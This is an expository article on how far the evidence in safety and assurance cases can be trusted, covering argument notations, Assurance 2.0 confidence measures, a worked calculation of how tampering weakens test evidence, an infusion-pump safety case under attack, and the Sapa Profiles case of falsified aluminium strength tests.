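# Trustworthiness of evidence in safety and assurance cases: altered tests, compromised build tools and supply-chain attacks

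## What an assurance case asks of its evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, usually safety or security, in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case, and its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For example, a vehicle may be acceptably safe on public roads but not on rough ground. Railways, aviation, nuclear power and medicine use such cases, and AI developers have begun to write them.

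The readers of an assurance case are mostly regulators or customers who must decide whether to let the system run. They cannot repeat the developer's work, so they depend on others' records, such as test reports, inspection certificates and scan results. If those records are false, or concern something other than the delivered system, the argument based on them does not support its conclusion, however carefully it was written.

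The older way to certify a system is to check that its makers followed a standard. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, uses the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, which list 71 objectives for the most critical software but give no explicit reasons why meeting them is enough. An assurance case states those reasons. Rushby grants that airliners are extraordinarily safe under the existing guidelines, but he worries that this record is a poor guide to how well the guidelines will work for new kinds of system.

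### Where regulators ask for one

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Assessing Confidence in Safety Evidence* (Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives the British defence standard 00-56 as an example of a standard that often requires a safety case. Carmakers use safety cases to show that they comply with ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles. A newer standard on vehicle cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, explicitly requires "cybersecurity cases", according to *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020). In the 51 papers it reviews, compliance with standards and regulation was the most common specific reason for writing a security case.

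Driverless vehicles are the latest addition. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and that their test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from the industry partnership ERTICO, describes the framework as built on a "structured safety case approach". The drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a record of the forum's March session on the website GlobalAutoRegs. This gives manufacturers more freedom in how they argue that their vehicles are safe, but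 it also makes the regulator more dependent on evidence that manufacturers generate. The United States has gone less far. In July 2026 its road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a consultation on voluntary guidance in which the safety case is one possible chapter, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a record, such as a test report or a certificate, on which a claim rests. The argument connects them: it is the set of reasons why this evidence, if sound, establishes that claim. A main claim such as "the train is safe" is too vague for any single record to settle, so the author breaks it into smaller claims until each one is within reach of a test or an inspection. For a train's brakes, a much simplified case might look like this:

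- Claim: from top speed, the train stops within the distance that the signals allow, on every route it will serve.
  - Argument: this holds if the brakes are strong enough on dry and wet rail, if they remain so with one brake unit out of action, and if the control software applies them on command.
    - Smaller claim: the brakes are strong enough on dry and wet rail. Evidence: a report of stopping trials on a test track.
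    - Smaller claim: the loss of one unit leaves enough force. Evidence: a report of trials with a unit disabled.
    - Smaller claim: the software applies the brakes on every command. Evidence: the software's test log.

Someone must also justify the argument line by showing that no other condition matters. A reviewer who asks about ice on the brake discs has found a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument.

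Engineers usually draw such cases in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, claims are called "goals" and items of evidence are called "solutions". "Strategies" break goals down into smaller goals until each ends in a solution. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard, has much the same structure but puts more emphasis on the written justification for each step.

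### Relevance and trustworthiness

A reviewer reading the report of the stopping trials has to judge both its relevance and its trustworthiness. The report is relevant if a trial of this kind bears on the claim. It is trustworthy if the trial happened as described, on the train that the operator will receive. An accurate report of trials on dry rail is trustworthy but does not support a claim about wet rail. Invented figures for wet rail would not support that claim either, although they are relevant.

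Nair and colleagues also distinguish trustworthiness from relevance, which they call "appropriateness". They draw on interviews with safety experts and 16 assessment checklists to break trustworthiness down into the people who made the record, the process they followed, the tools they used, the form and content of the document, and any past use of it in a similar setting. Under people they include independence, which means that whoever writes a system's hazard log should not also verify it.

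The distinction can be part of the argument itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend two steps between a record and the claim that it is meant to support. The lower step establishes "something measured": in 40 trials on wet rail, the train stopped within 900 metres. The upper step leads from there to "something useful", that the train will stop in time in service, and relies on a theory of how trials predict service. A doubt about relevance strikes the upper step. A forged report strikes the lower one, and no theory can repair it. (Evidence can also pass on both counts and carry little weight, if the same record would be about as likely were the claim false.)

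### Evidence about evidence

In practice, assessors mostly leave their reasons for trusting a record unstated. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a pattern for stating them in a set of argument templates for autonomous systems. The pattern splits the statement "the evidence demonstrates X" into two claims. The report itself supports the first, that the evidence purports to demonstrate X, but the second, that the evidence is trustworthy, needs separate support. They suggest expanding "trustworthy" into attributes such as consistent, traceable and reliable, and supporting these with good process, competent people, tools that track versions, and adequate security.

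They suggest turning reasons for trust that recur throughout a case into a separate top-level claim. This is sensible because one problem can undermine many pieces of evidence. If one laboratory ran all the brake trials, a single dishonest manager could compromise all ten of its reports, so they would not be independent evidence. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI systems that act in the physical world, likewise warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

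The pattern's diagram includes a warning that "evidence about evidence could get horribly recursive." For example, the report of the brake trials depends on a speed sensor, whose calibration certificate depends on the calibration laboratory, whose accreditation depends on an inspector's report. Each further record could also be wrong or made up. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) describes a method for security cases that has the same problem, because it adds a claim about confidence in the evidence and then requires evidence for that claim too.

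People, rather than logic, end the chain by deciding that they have enough evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the justification must first be "indefeasible", meaning that its authors have looked hard for doubts and are confident that no credible one remains that could change the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method, describes three ways to resolve a doubt: analysis may defeat it, a change to the system or the case may mitigate it, or it may stay in the case as a residual doubt. For a residual doubt, the case's authors weigh the likelihood and severity of the problem, then accept the risk or do more work. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that this judgement be conscious and recorded in the case. The train's assessors might therefore rely on the accreditation body's assessment of the calibration laboratory, record that they have done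 so, and stop there.

How much support is enough remains an open question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which applies the method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, finds that the method sets no fixed threshold and leaves practitioners to propose their own. One numerical measure, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), is the number of doubts resolved out of the number raised. This count ignores how serious each doubt is, so a case could resolve nineteen of twenty doubts and still leave open whether the test laboratory invents its results.

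Nair and colleagues go further and calculate confidence in the evidence. In their example, an assessor answers four questions about a hazard log, such as whether a different person verified it, giving each a grade from 1 to 5 and a degree of confidence in that grade. An algorithm combines the answers and leaves 16.8% of the total unassigned, as explicit doubt. Quantifying the doubt is useful, but the paper rates confidence in the log as "medium" although 73% of the total lies on "high" or "very high", apparently because it takes the median of the five percentages rather than of the distribution. In any case, the inputs are one person's opinions, so the regress ends with the assessor's judgement.

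Every version of the stopping rule deals only with doubts that somebody has raised, and a competent forger tries to keep doubts from arising. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, an earlier manifesto for their method, concede that a case stops being indefeasible where there may be doubts that its authors do not know about.

### Honest mistakes

Evidence can be untrustworthy even if nobody has forged it. Nair and colleagues mention a tester who inadvertently tests a different version of the system. If someone testing brake software loads last month's release, the log will accurately describe a version that won't be used on passenger trains. They also mention a faulty test oracle, the rule or program that decides whether a result counts as a pass. An oracle for the brakes might check that the software acknowledged the command but not that the brakes closed.

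In their 2020 manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby turn these possibilities into claims that a case should defend: the oracle is sound, the test procedure is sound, the software under test is the actual software, and nothing else could undermine the testing. In one of their examples, developers have checked an oracle extensively against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since, those checks give no information about how the oracle performs on the changed ones, and without knowing more, Bloomfield and Rushby set the value of this evidence at zero. They also replace the phrase "passed N tests" with N successive successes and no other failures, because the original wording can mislead: it is true of almost any system if failures along the way are ignored.

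Bloomfield and Rushby propose packaging test results with the oracle, the test suite, the platform, and the versions of the requirements and the software, then binding the package with a cryptographic checksum. The checksum is a hash, a short value calculated from a file. In practice the hash changes if the file changes, and anyone can recalculate it and compare. If the hash of the delivered software differs from the hash in the test log, the tester tested different software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says the main claim at the top of the case should likewise name the versions of the system and model that it covers.

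### Deliberate failures

Someone who sets out to deceive has more ways to do it:

- They can alter the record. The train stops in 1,050 metres and the report gives 850.
- They can rig a tool. If the measuring software subtracts 200 metres, an honest tester will write down a false figure in good faith.
- They can deliver something other than what the tester tested, by preparing a special unit for the trials or by changing the product afterwards.
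- They can build a system that behaves differently when tested. The brake software recognises the test track and brakes harder there. The report is accurate and the train is the right one, yet the claim about ordinary service is false.

Deka and Sarkar (2026), in *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain*, sort failures of paperwork in the car industry along similar lines. Their categories include fabricated records, use of the wrong test procedure (which covers specially prepared units), and products engineered to behave differently under test. They add sign-off by people without the authority to give it, and false supplier certificates that pass unaltered into customers' files. Routine document checks uncovered none of their 13 public cases. They acknowledge that failures caught by routine checks seldom become public, so the figure does not measure how often the checks work. They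 also work for a company that develops software for processing such documents. Their point about products that recognise a test is harder to dispute. Better records would not expose such a product, because the records contain no error, so somebody has to measure it outside the test.

These failures don't necessarily show that the brakes are weak. A forged report is what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, because it takes away the reason for believing the claim without proving the claim false. The train may stop perfectly well, but that report doesn't justify saying so.

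### How software reaches its users

Software gives a deceiver extra opportunities because customers rarely run the source code that programmers write. A build pipeline, the automated steps and machines that turn source code into a release, produces the file that customers install, called an artefact. Whether the findings of a source code review also hold for the artefact depends on the pipeline, and anyone who controls the pipeline can make the artefact differ from the source code.

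Most programs also have dependencies, which are software written by others that a program needs to be built or run. The brake software might use a stranger's library to read sensor data, and that library might use another stranger's library. Each library has its own authors and build pipeline, and the train maker may know little about them.

Recalculating a file's hash reveals whether the file has changed since the original hash was recorded. *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs* (2025) proposes protecting the test records of AI agents this way. But an attacker who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can defeat the check. A digital signature prevents this unless the attacker can also use the secret key needed to make one. The signature shows that the key was used to sign the file and that the file has not changed since, but not that the file was harmless when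 signed or that the key's owner signed it. A malicious artefact can also have a signed and accurate record of how it was made.

A supply-chain attack exploits this dependence on others. The attacker reaches the target indirectly, through a supplier, tool, dependency or update that the target trusts. One altered library can reach every company that uses it. If the altered component is a testing tool, it can also produce the evidence that those companies put in their assurance cases.

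## A medical device's safety case when malice is considered

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets. It can kill by giving too much or by stopping, so it is a natural subject for a safety case. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud outline a case for such a device in *Security-Informed Safety* (2013). They first assume that failures are accidental, then review the claims to see which ones change if somebody wants the device to fail. The outline doesn't describe a real pump or include any evidence, but it shows where a safety case depends on trustworthy suppliers, tools and records.

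Safety engineers have traditionally left attackers to their colleagues in security. In the paper's terms, safety means protecting the environment from the system, and security means protecting the system from the environment. Each discipline has its own standards and culture. Safety engineers could assume that no attacker would reach a system that ran on special hardware and was isolated from outside networks. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this isolation is often a myth and that safety systems now use ordinary commercial hardware and software. A follow-up paper, *Security-Informed Safety* (Netkachova and Bloomfield, 2016), calls a safety case that ignores security "incomplete and unconvincing".

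### From the ward to the test bench

Adapted to a pump and slightly reworded, the main claims are:

- C0: the pump in use delivers its service safely.
  - C11: it does so at first.
    - C22: the staff have adequate training.
    - C21: the pump has the right configuration.
      - C31: the pump that the hospital bought is sound.
        - C41: the pump that somebody evaluated is sound.
          - C51: it has the required safety properties.
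          - C52: its developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards.
          - C53: its design is suitable.
        - C42: the supply chain delivers an equivalent pump.
  - C12: it will go on doing so, whatever faults and changes occur.

The hospital cares about C0, but it has probably never tested the pump on the ward. The supplier, a user or a third party evaluated an example, perhaps years ago and in another country. The hospital therefore needs both C41, that the example was sound, and C42, that the pump on the ward is equivalent to it, since the factory may have changed the motor after the evaluation.

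Bloomfield and colleagues warn that C42 can be hard to support when a digital system has undergone "small" changes. One altered line in the dosing software could multiply the dose by ten without changing the model number on the device's casing.

### What changes once attackers are assumed

Bloomfield and colleagues then review the claims with attackers in mind:

| Claim | What the possibility of attack adds |
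|---|---|
| C0: safe service | A description of the likely attackers and their resources; new claims that the pump protects confidential information and does not help attacks on itself or on others |
| C12: sound in future | Malicious events alongside accidental ones; defences that weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten the equipment's working life |
| C21 and C22: configuration and training | The same wording, with more independent checking, tighter access to configuration tools and security training |
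| C41 and C42: sound example, equivalent delivery | The same wording, but C42 becomes "particularly significant" |
| C51: safety properties | Security functions, which may conflict with reliability and availability |
| C52: vulnerabilities and hazards | Threats during the whole life cycle and threats to the evidence |
| C53: suitable design | Security controls, and changes to how people operate the device |

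Some of these additions conflict with safety. Netkachova and Bloomfield point out that engineers design many railway and power systems to stop when something is wrong, which makes it relatively easy for an attacker to halt the service. A pump that stops whenever its sensors disagree has the same weakness, because an attacker who can make one sensor misread can cut off the drug.

Entry C52 is the important one for the trustworthiness of evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues say that it must now cover "malicious threats to evidence", and both of their examples involve tools. Safety standards already require developers to justify their trust in the tools they use. To account for attackers, developers must also consider that a tool might insert code of its own or deliberately not report what it finds.

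A compiler that inserts code changes the pump, so a review of the source code no longer describes the software that controls the dose. An analysis tool that hides defects leaves the pump unchanged but falsifies the report about it. People usually gain trust in an analysis tool by running it on programs with known defects and counting how many it finds. This works well for catching accidental faults in the tool, but a malicious tool could report every planted defect and still omit the one its author wants to keep.

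Bloomfield and colleagues expand C52 accordingly. The original outline covered only vulnerabilities in the product (C63). They add one claim organised by life-cycle stage (C64) and another by organisation (C65), and suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. The map would be useful even for a hospital that fears no particular attacker. If it showed that one contractor wrote the dosing software, chose the analysis tool and signed the test report, a reviewer would know that the case depends on that contractor's honesty.

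The outline deals with the threat to evidence in C52, which sits beneath C41 and so concerns the evaluated pump. Somebody could also forge the delivery records behind C42 or the training certificates behind C22. C64 and C65 may be meant to cover these documents, but a reader following the diagram would look for forged evidence in only one branch. A separate top-level claim about trust in the evidence, as in the templates for autonomous systems, would cover the other branches too.

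C42 needs more work, even though its wording is unchanged. A matching model number and software version are reasonable evidence of equivalence when only accidents are considered, but poor evidence when there may be an attacker, because anyone who substitutes the software can also copy the label. The hospital would have to compare the software itself, for instance by its hash, with a record that the supplier of the substitute could not alter. Bloomfield and colleagues show how to match claims with security controls from a catalogue by the American standards agency NIST, such as separating duties and restricting who may change a configuration. Their worked mapping covers C0 and C21 but leaves C42 and C52 for others to fill in.

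They also describe a tool under development that assesses a product with a questionnaire and automatically imports the resulting evidence into the safety case. This would reduce labour and copying errors, but it would also send many pieces of evidence through one program, where a fault or back door could affect all of them at once.

### What tampering does to a passed test

Suppose that C41 rests on a single test and the assessor sees only the word "pass" in a file. The strength of that evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the recorded pass is if the pump is sound than if it is unsound. Let a sound pump pass with probability p = 0.99 and an unsound one with probability q = 0.05. (All numbers in this calculation are illustrative.) If the record is certain to match the test's actual result, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8.

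Now let t be the chance that a person or a tool records a fail as a pass. A pass can then enter the file in two ways. Either the pump passed, or it failed and somebody falsified the result. For a sound pump the two add up to p + t(1 − p), and for an unsound one to q + t(1 − q), so:

likelihood ratio = (p + t(1 − p)) / (q + t(1 − q))

Tampering barely changes the top of this fraction, because sound pumps seldom fail the test, so a forger has few failures to change. It can greatly increase the bottom, because most unsound pumps fail. The table compares the ordinary test with a far stricter one, which an unsound pump passes only once in 10,000 attempts (q = 0.0001).

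| Chance that a fail becomes a pass (t) | Ratio, ordinary test | Ratio, strict test |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 19.8 | 9,900 |
| 0.001 | 19.4 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 16.6 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 6.8 | 9.9 |

A 1% chance of tampering reduces the ordinary test's strength by about a sixth and the strict test's by 99%. The strict test loses so much because an unsound pump is far more likely to get a recorded pass through tampering than through luck. However strict the test, the ratio cannot exceed 1/t, which is 100 when t is 0.01. At t = 0.1, the strict test is only half as strong as an ordinary test with no chance of tampering. If a laboratory writes "pass" without testing anything, t = 1 and the ratio is 1, so its report is no evidence at all.

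Protection against tampering therefore matters most for the best tests. Cutting t from 0.01 to zero would raise the ordinary test's ratio only from 16.6 to 19.8, so the money might be better spent on a stricter test. Cutting t to 0.001 would multiply the strict test's ratio by nine.

Repeating a test helps less if the results travel by the same route. Suppose a pump passes the ordinary test twice and both results go through one database, which has a 0.01 chance of having been rigged to turn every fail into a pass. The combined ratio is about 79. With two independent databases, each with its own 0.01 chance of being rigged, it is about 277. If there were no chance of rigging, it would be 392. A third pass through the shared database raises the ratio from 79 to about 96, and further passes can never take it above 100. Three passes through independent databases give about 4,600. Ten test reports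 from one laboratory may therefore support C41 less well than two from independent laboratories.

The formula leaves out tampering that turns passes into fails, and it uses the same t for sound and unsound pumps. A supplier who knows that a product is bad has more reason to cheat, so t for unsound pumps, which is the value that matters, may be higher than the supplier's general record suggests. Estimating t at all is a harder problem, because nobody can count undetected forgeries. Zero is still a poor default, because suppliers of metal parts have altered failing test results for years at a time.

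### How Assurance 2.0 weighs evidence

Assurance 2.0, the method of Bloomfield and Rushby that separates "something measured" from "something useful", uses the same kind of ratio. Its authors say that evidence must do more than fit a claim: it must also discriminate between the claim and its opposite. Philosophers call a number that expresses this a confirmation measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give one by the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War:

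weight of evidence = log ( P(E | C) / P(E | not C) )

C is the useful claim, such as "the pump will not overdose the patient", and E is the measured claim, such as "the pump passed the overdose test". P(E | C) is the probability of E if C is true. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Taking its logarithm lets an assessor add the weights of independent items of evidence instead of multiplying their ratios. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not C is true has a weight of zero, and evidence against C has a negative weight.

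An assessor who judges evidence by how probable the claim is afterwards can overrate weak evidence, as one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples shows. They model a software test whose oracle, or pass-fail rule, may itself be wrong. A correct system passes with probability 98.53% and an incorrect one with probability 33.07%, a ratio of only about 3. After a pass, their confidence that the system is correct is still 99.49%, mostly because their starting assumptions already make a correct system about 98.5% likely.

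The example also contains an error. Bloomfield and Rushby's printed inputs give an incorrect system a 5% chance of passing if the oracle is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Its overall chance of passing therefore cannot exceed 30%, yet the example gives 33.07%. Those inputs imply about 14%, which would put the ratio near 7. The error does not affect their method, and they say the inputs were "plucked from the air".

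In their earlier manifesto, Bloomfield and Rushby describe an alternative measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. When t rises from zero to 0.01, the strict pump test falls from 0.9998 to 0.98 on this measure, and from 4 to 2 on Good's, using logarithms to base 10. Good's measure would be more useful to someone looking for tampering because the drop is easier to notice.

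Once an assessor has accepted the evidence as strong enough, Bloomfield and Rushby switch to the probability of the useful claim given the measured one. They set the probability that the measured claim is true, given the evidence, to 1, reasoning that this claim "should simply state what the evidence is". This assumption matters a great deal for forged records. They add that assessors can estimate this probability separately and multiply it in if they wish.

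That option should be the default wherever somebody has a motive to cheat. In the earlier example of the strict test, with even odds beforehand that the pump is sound, confidence after a pass is 99.99% if the record is certainly true and 98.99% if t is 0.01. The chance that the pump is unsound rises from about 1 in 9,900 to about 1 in 99, and an assessor who leaves the factor at 1 will miss that increase.

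#### Defeaters and residual doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to check whether the argument is logically sound and search for defeaters before turning to the numbers. Some defeaters are undercutting, such as a suspicion that somebody forged the test report. Others are rebutting, which means they are evidence that the claim is false, such as a second laboratory's finding that the pump overdoses. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a separate team might build a "countercase", an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. The team would need only one strong defeater to succeed, as an attacker needs only one weakness. This seems a good way to look for forgery, because people whose job is to show that the pump is unsafe have a reason to ask who could have changed the log.

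Software can help with part of the search. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, translate the statements in a case into logical rules and run a reasoning program over them to find gaps and contradictions. Their introductory example is a case arguing that a student named Tim is a safe driver. It claims that Tim has had no accidents, but a testimonial offered as evidence mentions a minor incident that never reached the official record. A program that catches such conflicts could expose forged records whose test dates do not match the delivery dates, but it would miss false records that are consistent with each other and the rest of the case.

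Bloomfield and Rushby sort the doubts that remain after the search by risk. A "significant" doubt is above the threshold of concern, so the developers must remove or reduce it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might exceed it. For example, ten unresolved warnings from an analysis tool may be acceptable, but a hundred may not be. If the total stays below the threshold, the group is "manageable". "Negligible" doubts, such as complaints about programming style, do not matter even in large numbers.

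The scheme works well for faults that occur separately, but doubts about tampering need more care because they can share a source. If ten test reports all came through the same database, the assessor should treat ten slight doubts about them as one doubt about the database, even if the ten look manageable.

### Counting doubts and leaving belief unassigned

Assurance 2.0 has two main rivals among ways to express confidence. One is the count of resolved doubts, which its users call Baconian after Francis Bacon, who held that people learn by ruling out alternatives. The count is not a probability and does not require anyone to invent a value for p, q or t. However, it does not reflect how serious each doubt is, which matters for tampering. If the pump's developers have resolved seven of ten doubts, adding the possibility of a falsified log changes the count only to seven of eleven, even if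 that doubt would remove 99% of the strength of the best test.

The other rival, Dempster-Shafer theory, lets an assessor leave some belief unassigned. An assessor who knows only that the pump passed might put 0.7 on "sound", 0.1 on "unsound" and 0.2 on "either". The belief that the pump is sound is then 0.7, and the plausibility that it is sound is 0.9, which is 1 minus the belief that it is unsound. Under ordinary probability, the assessor would have to divide the remaining 0.2 between the two answers. Nair and colleagues' method for rating a hazard log is related to this theory.

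That makes the theory attractive for records of doubtful origin. Discounting, a standard operation, moves a share of the belief into "either" when the source may be unreliable. If the assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that the pump's test report is worthless, the figures become 0.63, 0.09 and 0.28. Belief falls to 0.63 and plausibility rises slightly to 0.91, so the gap between them widens. This suits a suspected forgery, which weakens the support for the claim but is not evidence that the claim is false.

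Combining reports is more difficult because Dempster's original rule assumes that the sources are independent. If two copies of the same report each assign 0.7 to "sound", 0.1 to "unsound" and 0.2 to "either", the rule raises belief in soundness to about 0.9, although the second copy contains nothing new. Theorists have proposed many other rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. Their main criticism is that methods of this family use one calculation to judge whether the argument is logical, whether it survives objections and how strong it is.

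### The objection that such numbers mislead

The most thorough critique of quantified confidence is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), by Graydon and Holloway of NASA. Of the twelve techniques they examined, five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced the inventors' own examples, changed them slightly and looked for absurd results, which they found for nine techniques. Two of the other three had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had one that was unsuitable for this test.

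Several of their examples bear directly on bad evidence:

- In a case with 21 hazards, they replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that was almost entirely unfavourable. The calculated support for the main claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the good evidence about other hazards masked the bad. They then merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and support fell to 0.079.
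- In another technique, they changed confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 99.9%, and then to 0.1%. Confidence that the system was safe went from 89.5% to 90.0% and 86.4%. Somebody who had almost no faith in the hazard list would still, on this calculation, be 86% sure of the system.
- The checklist of Nair and colleagues asks whether a different person verified the hazard log, whether there are records of who attended the workshops, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers who are known to be hopeless, work independently and have attended everything. The answer to every question is yes, since a history of incompetence is also information about competence, and the log earns very high confidence.

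The example of the hopeless engineers is the most damaging to attempts to score trustworthiness, because it shows a method that measures whether paperwork exists, and a competent forger can produce that paperwork.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer each of these examples. They say that in Assurance 2.0 nobody calculates anything until the argument has passed its logical check. A reviewer would reject the claim about the badly supported hazard then, so good evidence elsewhere could not mask the weakness. For the incomplete hazard list, their method multiplies confidence in the remaining claims by confidence that the list is complete. The result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and practically zero when it is 0.1%. They dismiss the merging and splitting of hazards as contrived, because a case normally divides along natural lines and confidence in the parts will vary with their size.

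The reply about masking is convincing for visibly weak evidence, but less so for false evidence that looks strong. A forged passing result would satisfy the logical check just as a real one would, and the calculation would then start from a probability of 1 that the record is true. The reply about splitting hazards depends on assessors adjusting their estimates to the size of each part, which the arithmetic doesn't require.

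Bloomfield and Rushby's own method for combining evidence also has a difficulty. If testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and an independent analysis of the code gives 90%, they multiply the remaining doubts, 5% and 10%, to get 0.5%, so combined confidence is 99.5%. They then suppose that the assessor is only 90% sure that the two are independent and diverse enough, and multiply 99.5% by 90% to get 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the analysis appears to reduce confidence, though they conclude only that diversity adds little here. If the two turned out to overlap completely, testing would still provide 95% confidence, and allowing for that gives a combined figure of about 99%.

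The combined confidence depends heavily on how the claims relate to one another. Bloomfield and Rushby apply their rules to three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%. The result ranges from 55%, under the most cautious assumption, to 99.7% if the claims address the same concerns independently. They used to recommend two cautious rules for general use but dropped them because the calculated confidence at the top of a large case was always very low. Those rules may be worth using again where one attacker could have falsified several records, because independence is then the assumption most likely to fail.

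Graydon and Holloway anticipate other defences, such as the claim that a technique is accurate in most cases and fails only in unusual ones. They answer that this could be true, but showing it would require studies of how accurately typical analysts assess typical arguments. They also argue that a method needs to be more than systematic, since one that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable but measure nothing. A proponent might also say that assessors need some method. Graydon and Holloway reply that an unproven number may be worse than an unproven opinion because people trust it more.

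They found little evidence that any of the techniques worked. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated arguments on a five-point scale. When students rated the same argument again, their ratings differed by roughly 0.6 to 1 point, and the technique's results differed from the students' ratings by about as much. The researchers had used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters, which weakens the test. In a survey by Nair and colleagues, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but the experts had seen a presentation and no data on accuracy.

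Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers can suppress judgement. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather. Words can fail too, as when officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. According to slides on the method from NCC Group (2024), the security company that owns Adelard, the purpose of the numbers is to explore assessments and trade-offs and "not deliver verdict".

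The numbers are defensible when used this way. The tampering calculation can show that a hundred tests run through one database are weaker evidence than they seem, whatever plausible value t takes. It cannot be used to estimate how likely a hospital's pump is to be unsafe, because nobody knows t. The evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for is still missing. Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples with arguments and worked sums, not with trials in which assessors use the method and somebody checks the results.

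### What practitioners say they do

Most people who assess these cases seem to manage without such calculations. In interviews, 19 practitioners most often mentioned peer review, arguing over defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. The barriers they mentioned to using formal methods for assessing confidence were extra work, poor guidance, subjective results that are hard to interpret, and doubts about whether the methods can be trusted.

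*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports that at most two of the 19 named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence. The paper applies the method to an AI safety case anyway, since it might at least allow useful comparisons, but leaves open whether the numbers justify the effort. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the scepticism, including doubts that a nuanced judgement can be "reduced to a number", and hope that giving the numbers a supporting role will ease it.

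Nineteen interviews cannot establish how a whole profession works, and people do not always work the way they say they do. If the answers are typical, though, assessors rely mainly on reading the case and arguing about it. A good reviewer of the pump's case might ask who could have changed the test log, but somebody would have to inspect the database or test another pump to find out.

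## Altered strength tests and forged certificates for metal parts

For 19 years, employees of Sapa Profiles, Inc. (SPI), an aluminium manufacturer in Portland, Oregon, changed the results of failed strength tests and sold the metal as sound. Some of it went into NASA rockets and American defence missiles. The fullest account is the statement of facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) with SPI's parent company, which admitted everything in that statement. (Under such an agreement, prosecutors suspend a criminal charge while the company keeps to certain terms.)

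### From the test machine to the certificate

SPI made extrusions, which are lengths of aluminium shaped by pushing the metal through a die. It then cooled them, stretched them straight and sometimes hardened them in an oven. To check that the metal had come out right, its laboratory ran a tensile test, in which a machine slowly stretches a small sample until it breaks and measures the force throughout. The test gives three figures:

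- Yield strength is the stress at which the sample becomes permanently deformed.
- Ultimate tensile strength is the greatest stress it can bear before it breaks.
- Elongation is how much longer it gets before it breaks.

Industry standards set a minimum for each figure, depending on the alloy and how the maker has treated it.

A smaller SPI plant, known as TDA, made the extrusions for the rocket and missile contractors. Until the mid-2000s it sent samples to the main plant's laboratory with a paper form. A technician wrote the results on the form and faxed it back, and the TDA plant manager compared the results with the minimums. If a sample failed, the plant was supposed to test again or scrap the metal. If it passed, someone typed the figures onto a certificate and an employee signed it. SPI shipped the certificate with the metal, while the form stayed in a filing cabinet.

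### Two ways to change a result

From about 1996, the plant manager and others at TDA altered the forms by hand. They changed a 1 to a 7, or covered a failing number with correction fluid and wrote a passing one over it. Then they wrote "OK" beside the result and gave the form to an assistant, who typed the false figures onto the certificate.

In one order from 2002, test results were altered even though they came from an independent laboratory. Two contractors wanted about 45 extrusions for missile joints. The first two batches failed, and SPI told one contractor about the second failure. It sent four samples from a third batch to an outside laboratory, which reported four days later that all four had failed. Somebody at the plant then changed an elongation figure from 5 to 8 and whited out another failing result on the same page. The manager added the second contractor's name, and the plant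 used the altered page to produce certificates for both. Metal from that batch reached the Missile Defense Agency.

The other scheme ran at the main plant. Dennis Balius, who supervised the laboratory from about 2003, altered results in the company's computer system and told technicians to "bump" failing figures until they passed. He wrote instructions for changing results, originally to help technicians correct typing errors. He also had them run the testing machine too fast, cut samples to the wrong shape, and retest a failed sample only once when the standard required two passes. These shortcuts are harder to detect than a changed number because the recorded result may match the machine's reading.

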